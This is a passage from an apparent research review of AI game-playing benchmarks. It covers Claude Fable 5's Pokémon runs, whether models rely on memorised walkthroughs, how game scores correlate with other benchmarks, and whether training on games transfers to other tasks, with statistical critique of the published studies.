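Hu's first attempt at a comparison used Pokémon Crystal. In 763 turns, with several restarts, Fable 5 never got across the first route. Hu thinks the model has memorised this game's region less precisely. But Crystal is also old and well documented, so this failure is weak evidence about unfamiliar games in general.

In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu reports a better test on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game from January 2026 in which the player joins the criminal Team Rocket. Fable 5 played 2,000 turns over 8 hours 43 minutes, at a cost of $113.44, and got halfway through the first mission of the prologue. Hu estimates that this much progress would take a human 40 to 60 minutes and is about 1% of the game.

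| | FireRed | Sapphire | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after 2,000 turns | First badge, next route | First badge, second gym leader's door | Middle of the first mission |
| Equivalent human play | 2.5–3 hours | Not given | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $93.87 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | About 690,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | Not given | 905 |

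By percentage of the game completed, Fable 5 got about ten times as far in FireRed as in Team Rocket Edition. The gap in human playing time is smaller, between 2.5 and 4.5 times. Playing time is the better comparison because Team Rocket Edition is much longer, so each hour of play is a smaller percentage of the game.

The gaps in cost and output tokens may also be smaller than they look. Before the Sapphire run, Hu had rewritten the note-taking instructions and removed the advice to press no more than five buttons at a time. According to the Team Rocket post, its harness was the same as FireRed's, but if these changes were still in place, Sapphire is the fairer comparison. The new game cost 21% more than Sapphire, compared with 54% more than FireRed, and used 34% more output tokens than Sapphire, compared with 80% more than FireRed. The gap in progress would be wider, though, because the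 Sapphire run got further than the FireRed run.

The model wrote "blocked" 3.4 times as often in the new game as in FireRed, but it also wrote much more text overall. Per thousand tokens, the word appeared slightly less than twice as often.

Team Rocket Edition isn't completely unfamiliar. It keeps Pokémon's battles and menus, and the player's base is a warehouse from FireRed, which Fable 5 remembered as having password doors. Hu assumes that the model saw no guide to the game in training, but could easily have checked by asking it about the plot without showing it the screen.

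A memorised walkthrough may hide a model's failure to keep track of where things are. At turn 456, Fable 5 described a building in front of it as looking like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and walked on. At turn 1,570, it had to go to that building for a quest, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where the building was. In a familiar game, the model could have made up for its bad map by remembering the location.

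A single run is enough to establish that Fable 5 knew about the parcel in advance, but not to measure how much such knowledge helps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's PokéAgent times varied by a factor of 3.2, so luck might account for a good part of a threefold gap. The new game's first mission may also be harder to navigate.

Hu has proposed running FireRed with its map rearranged but its graphics and rules unchanged. This would be a cleaner comparison, but what the model memorised about the original map would mislead it. A low score could mean that the model explores badly or that it relies too much on that memory, and a model with no FireRed material in its training data might do better.

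### Pokémon and Tuxemon

Comparing several models can show whether those that do well on a famous game also do well on an obscure one. Fujinuma and colleagues tested ten models on Pokémon Blue and Tuxemon, an open-source game about catching and battling monsters. The models started with a list of button presses that reached the first gym and tried to speed it up, as in the SuperTux runs that started from a seed.

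| | Pokémon Blue | Tuxemon |
|---|---|---|
| Starting route | 160,021 frames | 105,400 frames |
| Largest improvement | No more than 1% | 6.9% (GLM 5.3), then 5.9% (Grok 4.6) |
| Edited routes | Every model beat the starting route at least once | Four of ten models never submitted one that reached the gym |

In Tuxemon, the unfamiliar game, four models broke the route with every edit they made, but the two best models found far larger savings than any model found in Pokémon.

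The rank correlation between the two games was −0.18. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results on a popular title don't predict performance on an unfamiliar one. Ten models are too few to show that, as Fisher's approximation makes clear. It converts a correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose uncertainty is easier to calculate:

*z* = ½ ln( (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*) )

For *r* = −0.18, *z* is −0.182. With *n* models, the standard error of *z* is

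1 / √(*n* − 3) = 1 / √7 = 0.378

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.923 to 0.559. Converting the ends back into correlations gives a range from about −0.73 to 0.51.

The result is thus compatible with either a moderate positive or a strong negative relationship between the games. With 19 models and the same correlation of −0.18, the upper end of the interval would have been about 0.30. Fisher's formula is designed for ordinary correlations, so the interval is only approximate for rank correlations, especially if the four models that failed on Tuxemon were tied.

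In the Pokémon ranking, all ten models also finished within 1% of the same starting route, so one lucky edit could move a model several places. Such random changes in rank pull a correlation towards zero even when the underlying abilities are related.

The pair is also a weak test of memorised walkthroughs, because an agent that starts with a working route doesn't need to remember the plot. Tuxemon's code is public as well, so models may have read some of it, even if they have seen far less about it than about Pokémon.

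### Obscure and newly made games

Another approach is to choose a game that few people have written about. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a board game about exploring a wilderness. The agent gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, and has to discover 21 scored objectives.

At first, models didn't seem to benefit from repeated play. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs. The models tired their characters too quickly, which shortens each day in the game. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

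That finding is now out of date. According to Epoch AI, frontier models have averaged above the median human score since the release of GPT-6 Astra. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Models can therefore learn an obscure game without a memorised guide, at least when they can play it repeatedly.

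However, Earthborne Rangers differs from Pokémon in more than familiarity. It is almost entirely text on cards and needs very little spatial reasoning, so Fable 5's trouble finding its way around an island would hardly matter. Players must also learn a long rulebook. The human baseline complicates the comparison further, because some of the 15 people recruited already had experience with the game.

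A newly made game gives better protection, since nobody can have written a walkthrough before the game exists. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, in the harness that preserved its reasoning, is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* describes a custom text dungeon that James made partly to avoid contamination, and that Opus 5 solved. But a model can succeed at a short puzzle or a small dungeon and still fail at Team Rocket Edition, because they leave out much of what makes that game hard, including a large world seen one screen at a time.

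Knowledge of older games can still help a model play a new one. Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, but ndwang notes in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* that it keeps the central pattern of the first game. A model that has read advice on building a deck for the original can use much of it in the sequel. A new game also stops protecting against memorisation once people publish solutions, because the next generation of models can train on them.

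### Changing the names or the rules

Evaluators can also keep a familiar game and disguise it, as *LMGAME-BENCH* did with the courtroom game Ace Attorney. It first asked eleven models to write out the evidence and dialogue of two cases from memory, and measured how closely the text matched the real scripts. Models with closer matches also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77.

This doesn't establish that memory caused the high scores, since a more capable model may both remember more and reason better. Remembering the scripts was clearly not enough for a high score, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 matched them almost equally well but scored 6 and 26 in the game.

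The researchers then replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget the game, and required them to explain each action. The correlation between script similarity and score was 0.87 in a six-model subset before these changes and 0.62 afterwards, although the researchers report that it "disappears". The p-value of 0.192 for the later correlation is consistent with a sample of six models. For a sample of that size, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.39 to 0.95, which includes the earlier 0.87, so the data can't show whether disguising the game worked.

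The disguise changed more than the game's familiarity. Neutral labels may make a story harder to follow, and having to explain each action may help a model reason. Testing the new names with the old instructions, and the old names with the new instructions, would separate these effects.

In a second check, for visual memory, *LMGAME-BENCH* asked six models to put ten shuffled frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros. back in order. Models that did this better tended to rank higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.71. The paper treats contamination as negligible because the result isn't statistically significant, but with six models the confidence interval, about −0.24 to 0.97, is too wide to rule out a strong correlation. The task is also a doubtful measure of memory, because a model can sometimes infer the order from how the scenery moves.

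Changing a rule can affect models unequally even when memory plays no part. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players bypass much of the strategy. The ban made no significant difference to several other models, which had never learned to exploit the card. In a famous game, Astra's lower score after the ban could easily have been mistaken for evidence of memorisation.

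### Giving every model the same hints

It is easier to add knowledge than to remove it. Phan and colleagues ran each model on their 25 text adventures twice, once without help and once with the games' official hint booklets in its context. The booklets give graded and often cryptic hints, not a full walkthrough. These are some of the results from July 2025:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Gain in percentage points |
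|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.2 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 29.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.4% | 60.5% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 14.7 |

The top four models were up to eight points apart without hints, but within one point of each other with hints. The original gap could come from differences in how much of the games the models had memorised or in how well they solved puzzles, because the hints help with both.

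Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same without hints, but hints raised Gemini's score by more than twice as much. Hints therefore don't put every model on an equal footing. With hints, the score also depends on how well a model can find the relevant advice in a long document and apply it, and the agent has less to discover.

In similar tests in July, Epoch AI gave models playing Earthborne Rangers a strategy guide written by an experienced player. The guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, and a later, more detailed guide had a larger effect. The models still scored far below the expert, so playing well required more than knowing the strategy.

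The same method could show how much a walkthrough helps Fable 5. An evaluator could write a guide to the first mission of Team Rocket Edition and have the model play the mission several times with the guide and several times without it. The map, rules and harness would be the same in both conditions, unlike in Hu's comparison of Team Rocket Edition with FireRed.

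## Do game scores predict scores on other tests?

People who quote a game result usually want to know about something else, such as whether the model could run a long software project. To find out what a game score predicts, researchers can give many models both the game and another test, then check whether the same models do well on both. Four groups have published such comparisons. Two found almost perfect agreement, one found little, and the fourth found that agreement differed from game to game. None used a game that takes thousands of decisions.

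### What a correlation across models shows

Most of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests. With *n* models, and *d*ᵢ as the difference between model *i*'s two ranks,

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E in a game and B, A, C, E, D on another test. Four models' ranks differ by one place between the two, so the squared differences sum to 4 and Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Pearson's correlation uses the scores instead of the ranks and measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.

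If game scores correlate highly with scores on another test, someone who knows how models rank on the game can guess fairly well how they rank on the other test. The two tests may still need different skills. A new, large model is usually better than an old, small one at both French and algebra, so French and algebra scores correlate across models even though knowing French doesn't help with solving equations. A high correlation also doesn't show that raising one score would raise the other. A developer could train a model on the game until it won every time, and the model might get no better at anything else.

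### Removing general capability

French and algebra scores correlate because both depend on how capable a model is overall. If each score correlates at 0.8 with general capability and the two have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

A residual correlation removes this shared part. The researcher predicts each model's score on each test from its general capability, subtracts the prediction from the real score, and correlates what is left. For example, a model that should score 60 in a game but scores 70 has a residual of +10. If models with positive residuals in the game also tend to have them on the other test, the two tests share something more specific. For Pearson correlations, with *x* and *y* as the tests and *g* as general capability, the result is

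*r*(*xy* without *g*) = (*r*_xy − *r*_xg *r*_yg) / √((1 − *r*_xg²)(1 − *r*_yg²))

This is zero for French and algebra. If they correlated at 0.8 instead of 0.64, it would be 0.16/0.36, or 0.44.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) applied the method to 51 models and twelve benchmarks of physical AI, meaning AI that must deal with real spaces and objects. Ten of the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions about images or video, and the other two require the model to point to a place in a picture. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.487.

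To measure general capability, the researchers combined nine other tests, including science questions and document reading, into the single score that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. After they removed the effect of this score, the average correlation fell to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 of 66 to 6. The two pointing benchmarks still correlated at 0.80, down from 0.86, so they seem to share a specific skill. But the correlation between a robot planning benchmark and a spatial relations benchmark fell from 0.73 to 0.20.

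Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that general capability accounts for roughly half of the agreement. Measured by shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, it accounts for about three quarters, because removing it lowers the correlation from 0.487 to 0.250 and the shared variance from 24% to 6%. The 0.250 is also an average that ignores minus signs, so chance alone would produce about 0.12 with 45 models. On the other hand, some of the nine general tests use images and video, so removing their influence may also remove some spatial skill.

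### Where games and other tests agree closely

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong et al., 2026) tested seven vision-language models on simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games, which a language model wrote and people helped refine. The models played each game for two minutes of game time, with a pause every second to give them time to choose their actions. The best model's average score was less than a tenth of the human median. But the ranking of the seven models correlated at 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of standard benchmarks.

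Ying and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since with only seven models, the 95% interval for the correlation with the outside index is about 0.64 to 0.99. The top six models' scores also don't differ significantly, so their order could easily change. On the ten public games, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first instead of third. The ranking on these ten correlates at only 0.82 with the ranking on all 100 games, which is lower than the correlation with the outside index.

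Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAME2REAL-BENCH*, got almost the same result with 25 models. They compared the models' scores on 1,000 questions about toy games with their scores on 400 questions about real images and videos. In one toy game, the model has to work out which face of a cube is on top after a series of rolls. Some of the real-world questions are about stages in assembling IKEA furniture. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the two sets of scores were both 0.935. The models answered questions about pictures instead of playing games, so they never had to explore a place or recover from their own earlier moves.

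This correlation is high partly because the models vary so widely in ability. The weakest have about two billion parameters and score around 12.5% overall, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 69.8%. When models differ that much, almost any two sensible tests will put them in a similar order. Among the seven models with the highest overall scores, the published results give a Spearman correlation of about 0.71 and a Pearson correlation of 0.66. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the gaps between leading models can differ greatly from one test to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points on the toy games and trails it by about two points on the real-world questions. Someone choosing between leading models would therefore learn less from the toy games than the overall correlation of 0.935 suggests.

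Neither study controls for general capability. If the toy games and the real-world questions each correlated with general capability at 0.967, they would correlate with each other at 0.935 even if they shared nothing else. That is plausible, because the main factor shared by the twelve physical-AI benchmarks correlated with general capability at 0.95.

### Whether a game example helps

Liu and colleagues also ran a small experiment on cause and effect. They showed four models a randomly chosen, solved toy-game question before each of the 400 real-world questions. The example might help if both kinds of question need the same reasoning.

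Overall accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points across the four models. On constraint questions, in which several conditions have to hold at once, accuracy rose by an average of 4.9 points. Most of that gain came from Qwen3.5-9B, which went from 24.3% to 39.9%, while the other three models gained about 1.3 points on average. All four models got worse on questions about fine visual detail, by an average of 4.9 points.

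One random example is a weak intervention, so this result doesn't show that practice on games would be useless. The gain on constraint questions may also have little to do with games, since any worked example might prompt a model to work more methodically. Giving the models a solved problem that isn't a game would test that explanation. Still, the experiment shows that a correlation of 0.935 doesn't guarantee an overall benefit from game examples.

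### Pokémon battles

Karten and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about competitive Pokémon. They added battle ratings for 16 models to BenchPress, a collection of scores from 83 models on 49 standard benchmarks. The rating estimates a model's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The highest correlation between battle ratings and any benchmark was 0.77, and the average absolute correlation was 0.45.

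The BenchPress scores have a simple structure. If each model *m* has two numbers, *a*_m and *b*_m, and each benchmark *k* has two weights, *u*_k and *v*_k, then

score of *m* on *k* ≈ *a*_m *u*_k + *b*_m *v*_k

These two factors explain 91% of the variation in standard benchmark scores but only 27% of the variation in battling. The comparison slightly favours the standard benchmarks, because the factors were derived from their scores. But scores on five of the benchmarks predict scores on the other 44 to within about seven points, so battling still seems unusual.

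It is too strong to call battling "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to standard benchmarks, as Karten and colleagues do. If the 27% works as it would in an ordinary regression, the predicted and real battle ratings correlate at about 0.52. The average of 0.45 is also close to the 0.487 among the physical-AI benchmarks, a figure that Navasardyan and Davtyan present as evidence of redundancy.

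Battling might measure something different because the opponent hides information and tries to exploit mistakes. Weaker models also tend to "panic", making further mistakes after a small tactical error and losing battles they could still have won. In a maths benchmark, a wrong answer to one question doesn't make the next one harder.

This result is weak evidence about long-horizon exploration. A battle lasts about 20 to 100 turns, with around nine possible actions per turn, and the harness describes the situation in text. The model doesn't have to find a building, remember a route or notice an item on the floor. The PokéAgent speedrun tests those things, but the organisers published baselines for only five models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99.

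### Which abilities a game draws on

Ying and colleagues tried to identify the abilities behind game scores. They rated each game for the abilities it requires, then compared models' scores on games that require the same ability with their scores on a related benchmark. The lowest correlation was 0.66, between games with hidden rules and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. The highest was 0.90, between games that require physical reasoning and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

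These numbers are hard to interpret because general capability would also produce them. Comparing matched and mismatched pairs would help, but Ying and colleagues report only matched pairs. If scores on the physical-reasoning games agree just as well with scores on a test of social reasoning, the 0.90 doesn't show that the games measure physical reasoning.

*LMGAME-BENCH* does compare each game with many kinds of test. It ranks eight models on its games and on 20 benchmarks, and finds different patterns for different games:

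- Sokoban agrees most with maths and coding.
- Tetris and 2048 agree with puzzle benchmarks such as NYT Connections, in which the player sorts words into groups.
- Candy Crush agrees with coding.
- Ace Attorney agrees with a language benchmark.

The researchers also reduced the scores to four factors, which roughly correspond to language and knowledge, coding, puzzles, and physical reasoning. Sokoban depends mostly on puzzles and physical reasoning, and Ace Attorney on language and knowledge. This supports their view that games combine abilities that other benchmarks test separately, but the same scores can be factored in other ways, and the labels are open to interpretation.

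Researchers tried to predict how eight models ranked in games from the models' ranks in language, physics, vision, maths and coding, using a weighted sum plus a constant. The fitted ranks correlated with the real ones at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. Even the Sokoban result establishes little, because with only eight models, an unrestricted fit with five meaningless predictors would explain 5/7 of the variation on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The researchers didn't allow negative weights, which makes a close fit by chance less likely, but they didn't test the formula on new models.

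The weights aren't stable either. In the first formula, maths is one of the strongest predictors of Tetris, with a weight of 1.98. When knowledge and puzzles replace language and physics, that weight drops to almost zero and puzzles become a strong predictor instead. The same change raises the correlation for 2048 from 0.25 to 0.73. Some labels in the printed table of benchmark ranks may also be wrong, because it implausibly puts GPT-4o first and o3 seventh on the AIME 2025 maths test.

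*LMGAME-BENCH* leaves Super Mario Bros. out of its main correlation and factor analysis because the scores varied too much between runs. With the harness, four of the eight models averaged between 1,419 and 1,498, with standard deviations across runs of 161 to 660. Three more runs of each could have put the four in almost any order. When the researchers included the game, its correlations with language and coding benchmarks were close to zero or slightly negative. Leaving it out was reasonable, but doing so removed the game whose scores correlated least with other tests.

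### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Models | Correlation | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GameStore and a general index | 7 | 0.94 | Played 100 two-minute games |
| Toy games and real-world questions | 25 | 0.935 | Answered questions about pictures |
| Sokoban and a formula based on five abilities | 8 | 0.93 (fitted) | Played a short puzzle game |
| 2048 and the same formula | 8 | 0.25 (fitted) | Played a short puzzle game |
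| Pokémon battles and single benchmarks | 16 | 0.45 on average, 0.77 at most | Fought short battles described in text |

Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.45 comes from comparing averages in one case and single tests in the other. An average over many tests cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at *r*, and a researcher compares the average of *k* tests with the average of *k* others. The two averages correlate at

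*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

If individual tests correlate at *r* = 0.487, as in the physical-AI audit, two averages of twelve tests each would correlate at 0.92. AI GameStore compares an average over 100 games with an index built from several benchmarks, while the battling study compares one game with one benchmark at a time, so both results could be true even if Pokémon battling were a fairly ordinary test. The fact that two factors explain so little of the battle ratings is better evidence that battling is unusual.

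How well a game's scores agree with a general index also depends partly on which tests the index includes. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places in the overall ranking, and GPT-4o rose by nine.

Noise lowers correlations. A test's reliability is the correlation between its scores and those from a repeat of the same test. With reliabilities *R*_x and *R*_y,

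observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*_x *R*_y)

If Super Mario Bros. had a reliability of 0.4 and a coding benchmark 0.9, a true correlation of 0.9 between them would be measured as 0.54. A low correlation can therefore mean that a game measures something new or that its scores are too noisy to measure anything well, and only repeated runs can show which. Noise may also partly explain why the Pokémon Blue and Tuxemon rankings disagreed.

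Each point on these graphs also represents a model in a particular set-up. Turning off GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mode lowers its overall score in Liu and colleagues' test from 69.8% to 28.3%, which would move it from first place to ninth, behind a model with four billion parameters. A game harness can also change rankings. On Ying and colleagues' ten public games, the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5% of the human median, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness, although the model changed as well.

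### What a convincing study would need

A better study would include more models. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.80 with 16 models, and 0.26 to 0.68 with 50. Models from the same family add less information than unrelated ones because they tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Nine of the 25 models in Liu and colleagues' study, for example, are Qwen models. A better study would also report the correlation among leading models separately, since people usually have to choose between those.

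To test whether game scores predict scores on other tests, researchers should have every model play several times in the same harness, so that they can estimate how reliable the game scores are. They would need at least one long game without a known walkthrough, and other long tasks to compare it with, such as software projects that take a person several days. We wouldn't learn much about long tasks by correlating scores on a long game with scores on exam questions.

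The researchers should then check whether the game adds anything to what general capability already predicts. They could fit

task score = *α* + *β* × general capability + *γ* × game score

on some of the models and use it to predict the rest, leaving out whole model families at a time. If the predictions are no more accurate than those from general capability alone, the game score isn't helping. The researchers should choose in advance some tasks that the game ought to predict well and others that it shouldn't. A game about finding the way through unfamiliar buildings, for example, should say more about navigation than about spreadsheets.

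Such a study would be expensive but feasible if it used a fixed portion of a game. Hu paid $73.50 for Claude Fable 5's run of Pokémon FireRed. At that price, five runs for each of 50 models would cost about $18,000, and most of the models would be cheaper to run than Fable 5. The long comparison tasks would probably cost more than the game runs.

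## Does training on games help with other games and agent tasks?

Even if two scores correlate across models, practising one task may not improve the other. To find out whether it does, researchers train a model on a game and measure how its score on something else changes:

transfer gain = score on the untrained task after game training − score before it

If a model completes 20% of shopping tasks before training on a puzzle game and 26% afterwards, its transfer gain is six percentage points. The gain can also be negative.

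Training on a game might help with new levels of the same game, other games, or tasks outside games, such as web shopping or mathematics. There is good evidence of transfer to new levels, at least when they aren't much harder than the training levels. Transfer between games occurs for some pairs but not others. Gains outside games are small and inconsistent, and other kinds of training often produce gains at least as large. All these experiments used models with at most about eight billion parameters, and mostly short tasks, so we can't assume the same results for a frontier model trained on months of Pokémon play.

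### Two controls

A model that improves on other tasks after game training might also have improved after training on almost any agent task. To check whether the game was responsible, researchers should give a second copy of the original model the same amount of training on non-game data. If that copy improves by ten points on a shopping task and the game-trained copy improves by six, a developer who wants a better shopping agent has no reason to use the game.

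The second control is for answer format. Small models often fail because the software can't read their reply, such as when a model writes a paragraph about going left instead of the single word the game expects. Training on any game with the same format can fix this and raise scores even if the model plans no better than before. Researchers can check by testing the model before and after training in several formats, or by counting valid actions separately from good ones.

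### New levels of the same game

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. TextCraft, where the agent crafts Minecraft items, and BabyAI, a simple grid world, are games or close to it. The others are WebShop (a simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and ALFWorld (household chores).

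They divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. Training only on easy tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard tasks from 16.0 to 47.4 in TextCraft and from 47.9 to 76.1 in BabyAI. Training on the hard tasks raised it to 57.3 and 77.9, so training on easy tasks produced about three quarters of the gain from training on hard tasks in TextCraft and nearly all of it in BabyAI.

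*Orak* trains models by imitation instead of trial and error. It recorded stronger models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, playing 12 games and kept the highest-scoring runs. It then trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to reproduce the reflections, plans and actions in those runs.

In the fighting game Street Fighter III, the training recordings used the character Ken and the test used Chun-Li, who has different moves. The 3B model's score rose from 12 to 40 and the 1B model's from 0 to 42. On new maps in Slay the Spire, both models' scores rose from 0, to 10.7 and 8.0 respectively. Neither model improved on a new StarCraft II map or an unseen level of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by moving words.

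The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the models choosing valid actions more often. They also trained the 3B model on the same number of examples from the worst runs, which should teach much the same format and so helps show how much the quality of play mattered. In Slay the Spire, this worked almost as well as training on the best runs (8.7 against 10.7), so format probably accounts for most of that gain. But in Street Fighter III the model reached only 18 instead of 40, and in the role-playing game Darkest Dungeon its score fell from 87.2 to 40.0. The model therefore seems to have copied its teachers' play as well as their answer format, though bad runs may also contain more invalid actions.

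Transfer to much harder levels is weaker. Chen and colleagues first taught a model to predict how Sokoban responds to its moves, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 6 × 6 boards with one box. A 1.5B model trained this way solved 59.8% of puzzles of that size. On 10 × 10 boards with two boxes, the trained agent solved 0.9%, compared with 0.1% for a baseline. Chen and colleagues also describe the baseline as a model trained directly on the harder puzzles, in which case the difference isn't a transfer gain as defined here. They ran each experiment only once.

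### From one game to another

*LMGAME-BENCH* trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on Sokoban, again with a 6 × 6 board and one box. It then tested the model on larger Sokoban boards, a tiny version of Tetris and several other tasks, using two kinds of prompt. One asked the model to write down its thoughts before acting, and the other asked only for the actions. The table gives success rates for the untrained model and for the model trained with the same kind of prompt as in the test.

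| Test | Thinking first, untrained | Thinking first, trained | Actions only, untrained | Actions only, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 | 11.3% | 24.2% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| Sokoban, 8 × 8 | 5.9% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 12.9% |
| Tetris, simpler version | 9.0% | 17.6% | 1.6% | 34.4% |
| Tetris, harder version | 4.7% | 5.1% | 11.3% | 19.5% |
| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 37.9% | 43.8% |

Even in the game the model trained on, much of the gain depends on the prompt. When the model has to write down its thoughts first, training on 6 × 6 Sokoban more than doubles its success rate. But without that requirement, the untrained model already solves 21.1% of puzzles, and training adds only 3.5 points to that.

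The choice of prompt can't explain the Tetris gain as easily. In the simpler version, the trained model's better result (34.4%) is 25 points above the untrained model's better result (9.0%). A copy of the model trained on school mathematics showed little or no improvement in Tetris. This is the best evidence here that practice at one game can improve another, but it isn't conclusive, because the copy trained on mathematics never practised the games' answer format. Transfer was also weaker in the other direction, with a model trained on Tetris improving only from 11.3% to 13.3% on 6 × 6 Sokoban.

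*Orak* kept two games out of training, Super Mario and the number puzzle 2048. That left ten training games, or really nine, because all the Pokémon examples were too long and the researchers dropped them. These are the scores on the two unseen games:

| Model | Super Mario, before | Super Mario, after | 2048, before | 2048, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
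| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.8 | 34.4 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

All four scores rose, but random play scores 5.5 in 2048, well above either trained model. Before training, the small models often repeated a move that did nothing, and the software ends the game after five such moves in a row. The models may only have learned to make this mistake less often. The Super Mario scores had a standard deviation of about 7 to 12 points between runs, so the 3B model's gain of 2.6 could easily be due to chance.

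Training on Baba Is You alone raised the 3B model's 2048 score to the same 3.1, so including the other games didn't improve that score further. But its Super Mario score fell to 24.9, which is some reason to prefer a varied set of games. *Orak* reports an average 2048 improvement of 1,600% from this single-game training. That figure comes from gains of 0.2 and 3.0 points on starting scores of 0.1.

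Training on one game doesn't always improve play on a similar-looking one. Chen and colleagues tested their Sokoban-trained agent on FrozenLake, another small grid game, in which the player crosses ice without falling into holes. Its success rate was 15.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts stayed at 49.2%.

The direction of the effect can depend on the size of the model. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on Matrix Games, in which the player picks a strategy from a table of payoffs, and tested them on tic-tac-toe. The 1.5B model's score rose from 1 to 34, but the 7B model's fell from 40 to 23. The smaller model could barely play at first, so it may have gained a lot just from learning how to take a turn, while the larger model already had some skill to lose.

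In Xi and colleagues' five environments, training a 7B model on web tasks raised its BabyAI score more than training it on another game, TextCraft. The model scored 67.0 on BabyAI before any training, 78.0 after training on TextCraft, 79.2 after training on web shopping and 80.3 after training on web search. It probably learned something that is useful to most agents and that training on other tasks can also teach, such as how to act over several turns.

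### Web shopping

Several groups use WebShop to test transfer outside games. The agent searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a description, opens pages and buys an item. In the *LMGAME-BENCH* table, Sokoban training raises WebShop success from 7.0% to 19.1% when the prompt asks the model to write its thoughts first. Dropping that request raises the untrained model's success to 37.9%, a much larger gain than from the game training. With the shorter prompt, training adds 5.9 points, which could be chance in a test of 256 tasks. The paper also leaves WebShop out of its comparison with maths training, so there is no control with an equal amount of other training.

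In *Orak*, game training raised the 3B model from 0 to 8.4% on easy WebShop tasks and from 0 to 12.6% on hard ones. Because the model started at zero on both sets and then did better on the hard one, it may have had trouble producing valid actions at first. The 1B model got worse, falling from 2.7% to 0.5% on the easy tasks and from 1.9% to 0 on the hard ones. *Orak* didn't include a control with an equal amount of non-game training either.

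Xi and colleagues do provide such a comparison. These are their WebShop scores after training in each of the other environments:

| Trained on | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.30 | 28.59 |
| TextCraft (game) | 14.46 | 38.30 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 28.36 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA (web search) | 22.97 | 47.07 |
| ALFWorld (household) | 21.86 | 34.31 |

For the 7B model, training on web search gave almost twice the gain of training on the crafting game. This makes sense because shopping also requires writing a good search query and picking out the relevant details from long results.

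BabyAI training cut the 7B model's score by almost two thirds. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. They argue that the model came to rely on the list and then couldn't produce valid actions in environments without one. This is plausible, but the 3B model's WebShop score nearly doubled after training with the same lists. Hiding the list during some of the training would test the explanation. The 7B model's score also fell when BabyAI training came second, from 38.30 on WebShop after TextCraft to 23.0 after further training on BabyAI.

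Training in one environment improved performance in a different one in 28 of 40 cases, which covered both models and all pairs of environments. The average transfer gain was 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model, compared with about 51 and 41 points in the training environment itself.

### Mathematics, planning and general knowledge

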